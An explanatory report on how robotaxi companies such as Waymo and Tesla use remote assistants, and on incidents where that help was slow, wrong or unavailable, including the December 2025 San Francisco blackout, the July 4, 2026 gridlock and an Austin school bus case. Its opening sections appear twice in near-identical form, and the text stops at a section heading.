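# Robotaxi incidents traced to slow, mistaken or unavailable remote guidance

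## How a driverless car gets help from people elsewhere

In some robotaxi incidents, a driverless car needed help from a person in a distant office, but the help came late, was wrong or never reached the car.

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software. Robotaxi companies also keep staff in remote centers, because the software still cannot classify some scenes with confidence. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 of these staff on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for about 43 cars. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), so the ratio will have changed unless Waymo added staff at the same rate.

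Help usually takes the form of remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likened the job at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human trucker, whereas Waymo, in its letter, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's remote assistants wait in a pool and answer questions from one car after another, without being assigned to any particular car.

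### One request from start to finish

The exchange starts when the ADS encounters something ambiguous, such as a dark traffic light, an emergency scene or, in an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a construction site where oddly arranged cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo told Markey that its cars also send requests when the ADS could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. Such a request, which checks the car's reading of a scene before it proceeds, is called a confirmation request. The mix of requests shifts as the software improves. At the robotaxi developer Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

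Waymo's system then matches the request with an available remote assistant certified for that type of question. The simplest tasks are checking whether a car is empty or clean. The assistant sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car's sensors have detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation developed. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the remote assistant also sees what the ADS is about to do.

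The kind of answer the assistant can send depends on the car's question. Some requests need only a yes or a no. In a case in Austin that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, the car's prompt read "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). For other requests, the assistant marks a lane as closed or tells the car to use a particular one. In the most complex scenes, the assistant proposes a path. In Waymo's example, a car had to make way for a truck on a blocked, narrow street, and the assistant guided it to make more room by using a private driveway, which Waymo's software normally avoids. Motional's car instead stops and sends its own plan, which the human approves or replaces, for instance with two lane changes in a row to get around a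 jammed pickup area.

The remote assistant's reply is advice, which the ADS checks against current sensor data and can follow, delay or refuse. Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. That assistant then returns to the pool of assistants.

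Waymo wrote in its letter that a car's request is answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the time the assistant needs to look and reply. Transmission is a small part of that time. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centers and 250 milliseconds for its centers in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. Waymo gave no worst case, although Markey had asked for one.

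While a request is open, the ADS stays in control and keeps processing sensor data. According to Waymo, it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. But in a January filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services, that cars asking for confirmation at a dark traffic signal wait until a remote assistant handles the request.

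### Remote driving and the other kinds of help

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes the car over a data link. Under *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a remote assistant may advise the car or give it new goals, but anyone who steers or brakes it in real time is a remote driver. Transmission delay matters more for the remote driver. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a staff report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established such a figure for remote assistance.

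Tesla, which opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, uses both remote advice and remote driving. In a March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Tesla said its remote staff may advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short way forward or back, and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they may drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less (or, according to another part of the letter, only when it is stationary), and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving allows a car in an awkward position to move promptly, without waiting for an employee or first responder to move it. Tesla calls the remote driver a teleoperator in its crash reports.

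Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving. However, a specially trained employee can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from the lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States in November. The tool has little use while that pause lasts.

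The line between advising and driving is disputed. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's program in 2025 and, by Waymo's account, confirmed that it follows the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The safety researcher Philip Koopman countered in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. The answer depends largely on whether driving means working the controls or making the decision that sets the car in motion. Waymo is right under the wording of the California draft. But a one-word reply that releases a stopped car into traffic comes close to a driving decision, and I think Koopman's description fits such an exchange better than it fits a question about cones.

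## How a driverless car gets help from people elsewhere

In some robotaxi incidents, a driverless car needed help from a person in a distant office, and that help came late, was wrong or never reached the car.

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS). Robotaxi companies keep staff in remote centers because the software still meets scenes it cannot classify with confidence. In February 2026, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 of these staff on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). By November the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), so the ratio will have changed unless Waymo increased its remote staff at the same rate.

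The usual form of help is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likened the job at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human trucker. But Waymo, in its letter, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's remote assistants wait in a pool and answer questions from one car after another, without following any particular car.

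### One request from start to finish

The exchange starts when the ADS meets something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where oddly arranged cones make it unclear which lane is closed. A dark traffic light or an emergency scene can also be ambiguous. Waymo told Markey that its cars send requests even when the ADS could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. A request the car sends to check its reading of a scene before proceeding is a confirmation request. The mix of requests changes as the software improves. At the robotaxi developer Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

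Waymo's system then matches the request with an available remote assistant who is certified for that type of question. The simplest tasks are checking whether a car is empty or clean. The assistant sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car's sensors have detected, and can rewind the feeds to see what happened earlier. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the remote assistant also sees what the ADS is about to do.

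The assistant's possible replies depend on the question. Some requests call for a yes or no. In an Austin case described in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's prompt read "is this a school bus with active signals?" For other requests, the assistant marks a lane as closed or tells the car to use a particular one. In the most complex scenes, the assistant proposes a path. In Waymo's example, a car on a blocked, narrow street had to make way for a truck, and the assistant guided it to make more room by using a private driveway, which Waymo's software normally avoids. Motional's car instead stops and sends its own plan, which the human approves or replaces, for instance with two lane changes in a row to get around a jammed pickup area.

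The remote assistant's response is advice, which the ADS compares with current sensor data and can follow, delay or reject. Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. The assistant then returns to the pool of assistants.

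Waymo said the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time the assistant needs to look and reply. Transmission is a small part of that time. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centers and 250 milliseconds for its centers in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. Waymo did not give a worst case, although Markey had asked for one.

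While a request is open, the ADS stays in control and keeps processing sensor data. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. But some cars do depend on the reply. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that cars that have asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal wait until a remote assistant deals with the request.

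### Remote driving and the other kinds of help

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes the car over a data link. *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines anyone who steers or brakes the car in real time as a remote driver, while a remote assistant may advise the car or give it new goals. Transmission delay matters more for the remote driver. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a staff report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established such a figure for remote assistance.

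Tesla, which opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, uses both. It told Markey in March 2026 that its remote staff may advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short way forward or back, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only at 2 mph or less (elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary), and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving allows a car in an awkward position to move promptly, without waiting for an employee or first responder. In its crash reports, Tesla calls the remote driver a teleoperator.

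Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving. However, a specially trained employee can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from the lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo paused all its freeway driving in the United States in November (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the tool has little use while the pause lasts.

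Some dispute the line between advising a car and driving it. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's program in 2025 and, by Waymo's account, confirmed that it follows the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The safety researcher Philip Koopman countered in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. The disagreement depends largely on whether driving means working the controls or making the decision that sets the car in motion. Waymo is right under the wording of the California draft, but a one-word reply that releases a stopped car into traffic comes close to a driving decision. Koopman's description fits such a reply better than it fits an answer to a question about cones.

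It is unclear whether a person can remotely steer a stuck Apollo Go car, the robotaxi run by the Chinese company Baidu. Markey did not write to Baidu. Waymo's letter implies that some Chinese companies use remote driving, but it names none, and Waymo is a competitor. Apollo Go does have a customer service line. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that when many of the cars stopped in the city of Wuhan in March 2026, a representative said they knew nothing of a wider fault and could look into a case only with a vehicle number.

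That line is an example of rider support, which helps the passenger. Waymo's Rider Support team calls riders when the software detects an interrupted trip, and riders can reach the team through the app or the screen in the car. The team explains how to get out safely, while remote assistants respond to the car's requests for guidance. At Tesla, the same remote operators do both jobs, talking to riders over two-way audio.

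Police, fire crews and 911 dispatchers use a separate first responder hotline. California now requires companies to respond to these calls within 30 seconds, under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. At Waymo, the US-based Event Response Team deals with police, collisions and towing. Waymo counts the team's members among its remote assistants, which probably helps explain why news reports mix up the roles.

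If all remote help fails, someone has to go to the car and drive or tow it away. This is field retrieval, and Waymo's Roadside Assistance crew does it. Sometimes a police officer gets there first. At the scene of a shooting, an officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

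### Why a safe stop can block a street

A driverless car that cannot or should not continue its trip is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV draft defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not require the car to be out of the way. Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the freeway if no remote assistant responds, and Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose contact. But pulling over requires a free curb or shoulder and enough working software to get there. A car that stops in its lane may be unlikely to hit anything but may still hold up a fire engine, and on a fast road it may be in danger of being hit. The Next Web (2026) reported that some of the Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

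In California, a "vehicle immobilization" occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue driving itself, so someone must retrieve or drive it. The California DMV now collects data on these incidents.

In 2024 the Public Utilities Commission defined a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, for instance from a remote assistant. The definition applies wherever the car is, so a stop beside the curb can count. Waymo has objected that nobody can be certain in every case that the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop by hand, and that the count may include cars caught in a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The objection suits Waymo, but it is fair, because a stoppage event does not always mean a blocked street. The measure also misses some blockages, such as a car that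 blocks an intersection for 110 seconds.

A car waiting for an answer to a confirmation request may meet neither of these definitions, even if it is stopped at the entrance to an intersection. Its trip is still under way, so the software has no reason to pull over, and the wait does not count as a stoppage event for the first two minutes.

### How the chain breaks

Remote help is late mostly when there are too many requests for the staff to handle. Waymo plans its staffing from projected mileage and records of requests by city and time of day, which works as long as cars run into trouble independently of one another. When one event causes hundreds of cars to request the same help, staff cannot keep up, as happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity there is on an ordinary day, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how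 often their remote staff step in. Zoox did say that it monitors its assistants' workload and will take cars out of service or call in more people if the load gets too high.

Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its automated driving system would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. His office doubted this because of the Austin school bus case, in which an assistant answered "No" when asked whether the bus had its signals on, and the car drove past it. The type of question may explain why the system didn't catch the mistake. A car can use its sensors to check a proposed path for a cyclist, but it has little to check an answer about a bus's signals against, because its software has already failed to determine whether they are on.

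Of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned, only Tesla permits remote driving, so only Tesla faces the risk of a remote driver driving badly. The remote driver sees the street through cameras and with a delay. A speed cap of 10 mph limits the force of an impact but doesn't prevent the driver from misjudging a gap.

A car that loses its connection can't get remote help. Waymo can shift work to another center if one goes down, and Waymo, Motional and Nuro all wrote that a car without a connection brings itself to a safe stop. These measures are suited to one car losing its connection or one center going down. A fault in systems shared by the whole fleet could stop many cars at once, and crews would have to retrieve them one by one. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 cars stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", but that does not establish that the cars had lost their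 connection.

The last kind of failure occurs when people outside the company cannot reach anyone able to act. A police officer facing a robotaxi that is blocking the road needs someone to answer the phone, find the right car, and either get it moving remotely or send a crew. A company can meet California's 30-second rule without getting the car moved.

Remote help can start a failure or fail to end one that began without it. The Austin car had already stopped for the bus when the assistant's reply sent it on. If the assistant had said yes, the car would probably have stayed put. When a software fault stops a car in a lane, slow help only prolongs a problem that already exists. Better training or better-worded questions might have helped in Austin, while the stranded car needs a faster reply or a nearer tow truck.

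Waymo's software can treat dark signals as four-way stops, but the company had added confirmation requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. During the San Francisco blackout, these requests made some cars wait, and a backlog of requests prolonged the wait. Separating the two causes requires knowing when the car stopped, when the request went out and when the reply arrived. Waymo and Tesla both told Markey that they log their remote sessions, so they should have those times.

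## Cars left waiting for an answer

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars drove through thousands of dark intersections that day, but some stopped and waited for a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. By evening, the assistants had fallen behind.

Most of what outsiders know about the delay comes from Waymo. In January 2026, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, and Waymo answered in a filing on January 30. City agencies have since added their own records of what happened in the streets. Those records don't cover the remote centers, so outsiders still depend on Waymo's account of what caused the delay.

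### From noon to the end of service

Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo told the commission that for the first few hours its cars had no notable trouble with them and kept carrying passengers. There was at least one exception, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of several city departments. When firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. at the substation that caused the outage, a Waymo was blocking traffic there. SFMTA gave no reason for the stop. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power.

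At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests to remote assistance rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Some traffic signals had been out since noon, and Waymo did not explain why the surge came at five. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

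Waymo described the suspension as its response to conditions on the road. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said that after hearing of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, he called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and that Waymo complied. Axios did not say when he called, so the call may have prompted the suspension or come later, while the streets were still full of stopped cars.

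At first, several experts suspected instead that the cars had lost their connections and could not receive answers. Axios reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's later figures are evidence against a general loss of connection, because almost all of the long stops ended with the car driving on. Poor coverage could still have slowed some replies, but Waymo did not discuss that possibility in its filing.

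### Why the cars asked at all

The four-way-stop rule, under which each driver stops and then crosses in turn, covers only how to cross, while the confirmation request is about whether it is safe and appropriate to go at all. Waymo told the commission only that its cars request confirmation in some cases and then wait, to avoid entering an intersection inappropriately.

The cars probably ask for guidance because a truck or low sun can hide a lit signal, or a police officer may be directing traffic, as officers did at some intersections that day. Losing a few seconds to a needless request is better than risking a crash by mistaking a red light for a dead one.

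This trade-off makes sense only if the answer takes a few seconds. Three days after the outage, Waymo wrote that the practice had been effective in smaller outages. When a few cars reach a few dark traffic lights, someone is nearly always free to reply. Waymo did not mention a time limit after which a car that got no answer would cross by itself or pull over.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he had raised this question earlier in 2025. Under the engineering standard that defines levels of automated driving, level 3 requires a human who is ready to take over when the system requests it, while a level 4 system has to cope without one. Smith thinks a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or else reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would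 not, it arguably belongs in level 3. For the same reason, he wants the standard to set minimum requirements for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

A human driver also stops at a dark signal, as Waymo could fairly point out, but then goes when their turn comes, without needing another person's help. A car that stays stopped for several minutes after its turn has clearly come looks much like Smith's level 3 case.

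Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is right in that the waiting cars were doing what Waymo had designed them to do. But software and operations are hard to separate here. The number of people available to answer became critical only because the software made the cars wait, and Waymo's main fix was to change what the cars do.

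### How a backlog forms

A small excess of requests is enough to produce long waits. The following numbers are invented, since Waymo has not released the real ones.

Suppose 60 remote assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them 30 seconds. Together they clear 120 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, cars get their answers almost at once. If 150 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. The next car to ask waits 2.5 minutes for those 300 requests to clear.

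In this example, the assistants work at their normal speed, and demand exceeds their capacity by only a quarter. After eight minutes of the surge, 240 cars are in line and the wait reaches two minutes. From then on, each new car that cannot proceed without an answer will be stopped long enough to log a stoppage event. Once the surge ended, even if requests fell back to 90 a minute, the assistants would need another ten minutes to clear the 300 cars still in line.

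A real backlog would eventually level off, because a car waiting at one dark signal does not send a request about the next. San Francisco also had fewer cars than the example might suggest. Only 829 Waymos spent any time in the blacked-out area that day, so 300 cars waiting at once would have been more than a third of them. The actual line may have been much shorter, or the requests in it may have taken longer to answer, if assistants needed more time than usual to make sense of a chaotic intersection. Waymo did not give the commission the data needed to tell, which are the number of requests per minute, the number of assistants on duty and the distribution of waiting times.

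Waymo's remote assistants handle requests from its fleet across the country, so a surge in San Francisco could also have delayed answers to cars in other cities, unless Waymo kept some assistants back for them. Waymo has not said whether such delays occurred.

### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

In the example, each car can leave as soon as its answer arrives, but this was not always possible on the street. In pictures from that Saturday, Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others. Smith had also experienced this in person. To clear such a jam, the assistants may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as an independent case, as Smith suspects it may.

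Suppose one Waymo is tenth in the queue for an answer but is stopped behind another that is two-hundredth. An assistant spends 30 seconds answering the tenth request, but the car still cannot move. By the time the road ahead clears, the traffic at the intersection has changed, and the car may well have to ask again, which would waste the assistant's 30 seconds and add another request to the queue.

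Smith also speculated that the December jams may have been caused partly by a poor system for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. Smith had seen such systems in the wider industry, and they can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later confirmed that there was a backlog, in an explanation that Smith added to the post, but did not say whether bad sorting made it worse.

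There is some evidence of the blocking itself. A quarter of the incidents that San Francisco recorded that day involved more than one robotaxi. Speaking more generally, Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that the cars travel in a long line, and that when the first one does not know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

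### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area, or about 1.9 per car. This average doesn't show how the stops were distributed or account for how long each car spent in the area. Most cars may have stopped once or twice, or a few hundred may have stopped repeatedly while the others had no trouble.

Since a stoppage event lasts at least 120 seconds, the figures also give a minimum for the time lost:

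1,593 × 120 seconds = 191,160 seconds, or about 53 vehicle-hours.

The minimum total works out to an average of about five stopped Waymos at any moment over the eleven hours, in a third of a large city. But the stops were surely not spread evenly, and the minimum assumes that every car moved off as soon as it reached two minutes. If the average stop had lasted ten minutes, the total would be about 266 vehicle-hours. The judge had asked how long the stops went on before Waymo took corrective action. Waymo's reply included a timeline of the day but no durations, and the company treats its detailed stoppage data as confidential.

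The figures also do not show how many of the stops came from waiting for a remote assistant. Waymo says that some had nothing to do with dark signals and may have had other causes, such as erratic drivers. This is plausible on a day when traffic lights were out across much of the city.

Over 96% of the stoppage events ended with the car driving on. Waymo describes these cars as "driving fully autonomously", which is true of the driving but could mislead readers about the stop. A stoppage event by definition calls for outside help, so in many of these cases the car presumably drove on because a remote assistant had replied. The percentage also includes cars regardless of whether they waited three minutes or forty.

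In the remaining stops, people went out to retrieve the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 62 retrievals, all by its own roadside crews or tow trucks. Some of those cars were already parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo said police officers or firefighters moved two more of its cars, while the city documented at least four such cases.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The 23% that results from dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings is not a failure rate, because some of the stops had nothing to do with signals, and a car that waited six minutes for an answer and then crossed was probably included in both counts. The crossings show that the software could usually deal with a dark intersection, but not how often it needed a person to confirm that first.

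KQED wrote of "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", but 1,593 is the number of stops, not cars. Axios put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars at the time.

### What people in the streets reported

San Francisco's count is much smaller and measures something different. SFMTA, which runs the city's Muni buses and trains, found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on December 20, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came through 311, the city's non-emergency line, and others came from 911 calls, fire department leaders and Muni operators. The agency merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that named no location.

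The count rose sevenfold, and the true rise was probably larger, because city staff had little time to write reports during the outage and Muni's controllers mentioned more cases aloud than they recorded. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of slow remote assistance, because the earlier Saturday was an ordinary one with working lights. SFMTA cautioned that it is hard to separate the harm done by stranded cars from that done by the outage. Many of the 42 reports, but not all, mention traffic lights.

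The reports are most useful for showing how stops affect other people, which is where Waymo's figures are weakest. In seven of the 42 incidents, an immobilized Waymo blocked a Muni vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. A stop like that on a busy line delays dozens of people, but Waymo counts it as one stoppage event, the same as a two-minute pause on an empty street. Emergency crews also lost time, and a 911 dispatcher spent most of a 53-minute call to Waymo on hold.

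The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had taken its main corrective step of suspending service at 5:55 p.m. Part of this may be a lag, since people tend to call about a car only after it has stood there for a while. But Waymo still had to park its cars or bring them home, and a car on its way to a depot crosses dark intersections just as a car with a passenger does. While the old rule applied, each of those trips could have generated new confirmation requests. That would account for the late peak, but it remains an inference because Waymo has not published the number of requests after 5:55 p.m.

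If the inference is right, suspending service earlier would have helped more than suspending it faster. At 4 p.m. the remote assistants could still keep up with requests, so the cars could have returned to base without long waits for guidance.

### The fixes and the missing test

Waymo told the commission about two technical changes. One is an internal alert, in operation by the end of January 2026, that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. It is meant to let staff react sooner than they did on December 20, when the suspension came 55 minutes after the surge began. The other is a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there have more context and send fewer requests.

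The second change is more important. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors at a March 2 hearing that when the company tells its fleet about a regionwide outage, cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

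In the invented example, marking the region reduces the number of requests, and no line would form if they fell from 150 a minute to 100. The alternative is to add people. Clearing 150 requests a minute would take 75 assistants instead of 60, and the extra 15 would have to be trained, certified and at their desks before the line had grown. Waymo says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents, but Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, could not tell the supervisors how many people it had hired to handle surges.

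Some supervisors were more troubled by where the assistants work. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco, and Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the outage. On the evidence so far, Jain is probably right about the delay, which depended on how many assistants were free. The connection to the Philippines adds a fraction of a second, while the cars waited for minutes.

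The new arrangement removes the human check on the software in marked regions just when signals are out, drivers are confused and police officers may be waving traffic through by hand. Waymo has not discussed this drawback in much detail. Thousands of successful crossings suggest that the software can manage, but the evidence is weaker because Waymo has not said how many of them took place without human confirmation.

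There is no public evidence of how the fixes have performed in a real outage. Neither Waymo nor the city appears to have released request numbers or response times from any later blackout. When Mayor Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary in July 2026 to ask for stricter rules, he cited the December outage and the July 4 gridlock, but no second blackout. The fixes may have worked so well that nobody noticed a later outage, or no later outage may have been large enough to strain them.

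A storm in November 2026 flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there after several cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The episode points to a limit of the December fixes, since telling a car that the power is out does not help it through water. Marking a region as without power removes one type of request, but the next event that confuses many cars at once may produce another type, and handling those requests would then depend only on how many assistants are free.

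Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials, which would allow testing before the next power failure. SFMTA went further, asking the commission to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if a city requests it, on the road. Waymo argued in its January filing that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in that proceeding. Waymo is right that it had already changed the relevant software, but its fleet has grown since then, and a drill that showed how many requests a marked blackout still generates would be more convincing than the company's assurance.

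### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

More than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco on July 4, 2026, to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic. Over 30 of them blocked the event's only parking area for hours, according to a photo caption in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) describes a long line of stalled Waymos blocking a connecting road in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge.

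Waymo explained this incident differently from the similar one in December, and did not mention slow answers from remote assistants. It told KQED that extreme congestion had trapped its cars. Many drove away once the congestion cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. It told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had also contributed. The company declined to say how many cars had problems or how many its staff had to move.

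Waymo's critics did not blame remote assistance either. Uber, a Waymo competitor, wrote to the city's supervisors that Waymos had caused the gridlock by obstructing a few key roads. Uber's data showed that at 9 p.m., 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, twice the share on a busy Saturday during the previous year's Fleet Week air show. Waymo's obstructions could have caused this, but it also shows that cars with human drivers were hardly moving. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants regulators to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events, but he called the stalled Waymos only one part of a "stew of bad things".

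A remote assistant, however quick, cannot help a car move when the road ahead is blocked. Congestion and empty batteries are enough to explain most of what people saw, but they do not rule out a backlog of requests for remote help. Lurie wrote in his letter, as reported by KQED, that Waymos struggled with growing numbers of cars and pedestrians even before the fireworks began, and cars often ask for help in such conditions. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, wrote that people on the scene saw Waymos sit still for as long as 20 minutes. From the sidewalk, a boxed-in car looks the same as one waiting for an answer. Waymo has not released its response times for that evening, which would distinguish the two.

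ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) also quotes Lurie's complaint in the letter that, according to reports, the manual overrides meant for public safety staff "did not work as designed". An override is for a person standing next to the car, so its failure would slow retrieval in the field but would not show how quickly remote assistance responded.

In the December blackout, nearly all the stopped cars could drive on once they had an answer or a gap in traffic. On July 4, an unknown number could not, because they had drained their batteries while standing still. Any long wait carries this risk. Once the battery is empty, a car that a remote assistant could have freed needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

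### Fifty minutes behind two Waymos

A video from May 2026 is harder to assess. A woman filmed herself at a traffic light behind two Waymos that did not move when the light turned green. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* put her wait at 50 minutes. She sat through ten green lights as cars lined up behind her, then called 911. She posted the 91-second recording on May 20, and it has more than 4.3 million views.

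The video is good evidence that two Waymos blocked a lane for far longer than any normal exchange with a remote assistant should take. The exact length is less certain. Many city lights complete a cycle in one or two minutes, so ten green lights would usually take ten to twenty minutes. This light may have been slower, or much of the 50 minutes may have come after the 911 call.

No public evidence links the wait to slow remote assistance. The signal was working, so the confirmation rule for dark intersections would not have applied. The cars may have requested help and received no answer, or received advice that the software rejected. They may also have lost their connection, or had a fault that no advice could fix. In the last two cases, a faster response from a remote assistant would not have helped, and someone would have had to come and move the cars.

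## Wrong answers that sent the car ahead

In the Austin school bus case of January 12, 2026, about three weeks after the San Francisco blackout, the waiting car received a wrong answer from remote guidance.

The NTSB, which investigates transportation accidents but cannot issue rules or fines, is examining this and similar Austin incidents (investigation HWY26FH007). Its preliminary account, released in March 2026, is the main source for what happened that morning.

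### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

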